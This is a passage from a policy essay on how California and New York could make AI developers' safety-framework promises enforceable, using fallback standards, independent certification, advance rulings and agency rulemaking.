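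Suppose a developer writes, "We will apply appropriate safeguards when our holistic assessment indicates a serious cyber risk." This sentence has no test, score or specific safeguard, so the fallback applies. The developer can avoid the fallback by writing something like "A model reaches our threshold when it solves 70 percent of our 40-hour tasks, and we will then limit its cyber features to verified security professionals," so that the public knows when the company will act and what it will do.

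Another developer could still avoid the fallback with a clear but useless promise, such as "A model reaches our threshold when it solves all of our one-year tasks, and we will then remind users of our terms of service." The Endangered Species Act avoids this problem by requiring the government to approve each plan. California could do the same, or could accept a replacement for the fallback only if an independent evaluator publicly certifies that it is at least as protective. California could base its test of independence on Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers, which exclude organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic and people with close personal relationships there.

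Either condition makes the fallback a minimum standard that developers can meet in different ways, rather than just a way to make them disclose more. Developers would object that this brings back the kind of safety standard that SB 53 left out. They would also have a fair complaint if the state didn't keep its task set up to date, because an outdated fallback could block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. The Department of Technology would need new powers and technical staff to keep the task set current, as it can now only make recommendations.

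### Advance rulings

All these rules could be applied to a developer that sincerely doesn't know what its own wording requires. A developer unsure whether "deploying" includes in-house use could ask an agency before acting. If the agency chose the looser reading, the developer could rely on it until the agency announced a change. If the agency chose the stricter reading, the developer could no longer claim it lacked fair notice.

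The FTC already issues advisory opinions. It can withdraw one, but it won't pursue a company that disclosed all the relevant facts and relied on the opinion in good faith. For frameworks, the agency should publish both the question and the answer, because the public also relies on the text. It should also avoid suggesting new wording, so that the developer remains the only author.

A developer that benefits from the uncertainty might prefer not to seek an advance ruling, but being able to seek one would weaken its defense that the term was unclear. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said economic regulation can be less precise partly because businesses can ask for clarification. An advance ruling is less useful for a vague term. An agency can decide whether "deploying" covers in-house use by reading the framework, but to decide whether a filter that stops 95 of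 100 dangerous requests is "sufficient", it would have to evaluate the filter and the model.

Enforcers may not want to give guidance on how to comply. California's 2018 privacy law let businesses ask the Attorney General for such guidance. Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General, objected that his office would be giving private companies legal advice at public expense while also prosecuting them. In 2020, voters made a new privacy agency responsible for guidance.

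### Who could adopt these rules

California's courts could decide, without new legislation, to judge a developer's conduct by the text published at the time. Most of the other rules need legislation, and several need an agency with technical staff. New York is closer to having such an agency, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act can write rules. The office might interpret the duty to describe safeguards "in detail" as requiring a test, a score and a response for each threshold. It would have a weaker legal basis for setting the safeguards itself.

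A federal law could go further, and both companies have published proposals. Anthropic (2026) would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on those results. OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to make developers secure the systems they control. The agency in Anthropic's proposal would matter most for vague promises, because officials who could act directly on a developer's test results would have less need to prove that its safeguards were not "sufficient" under its own commitment.
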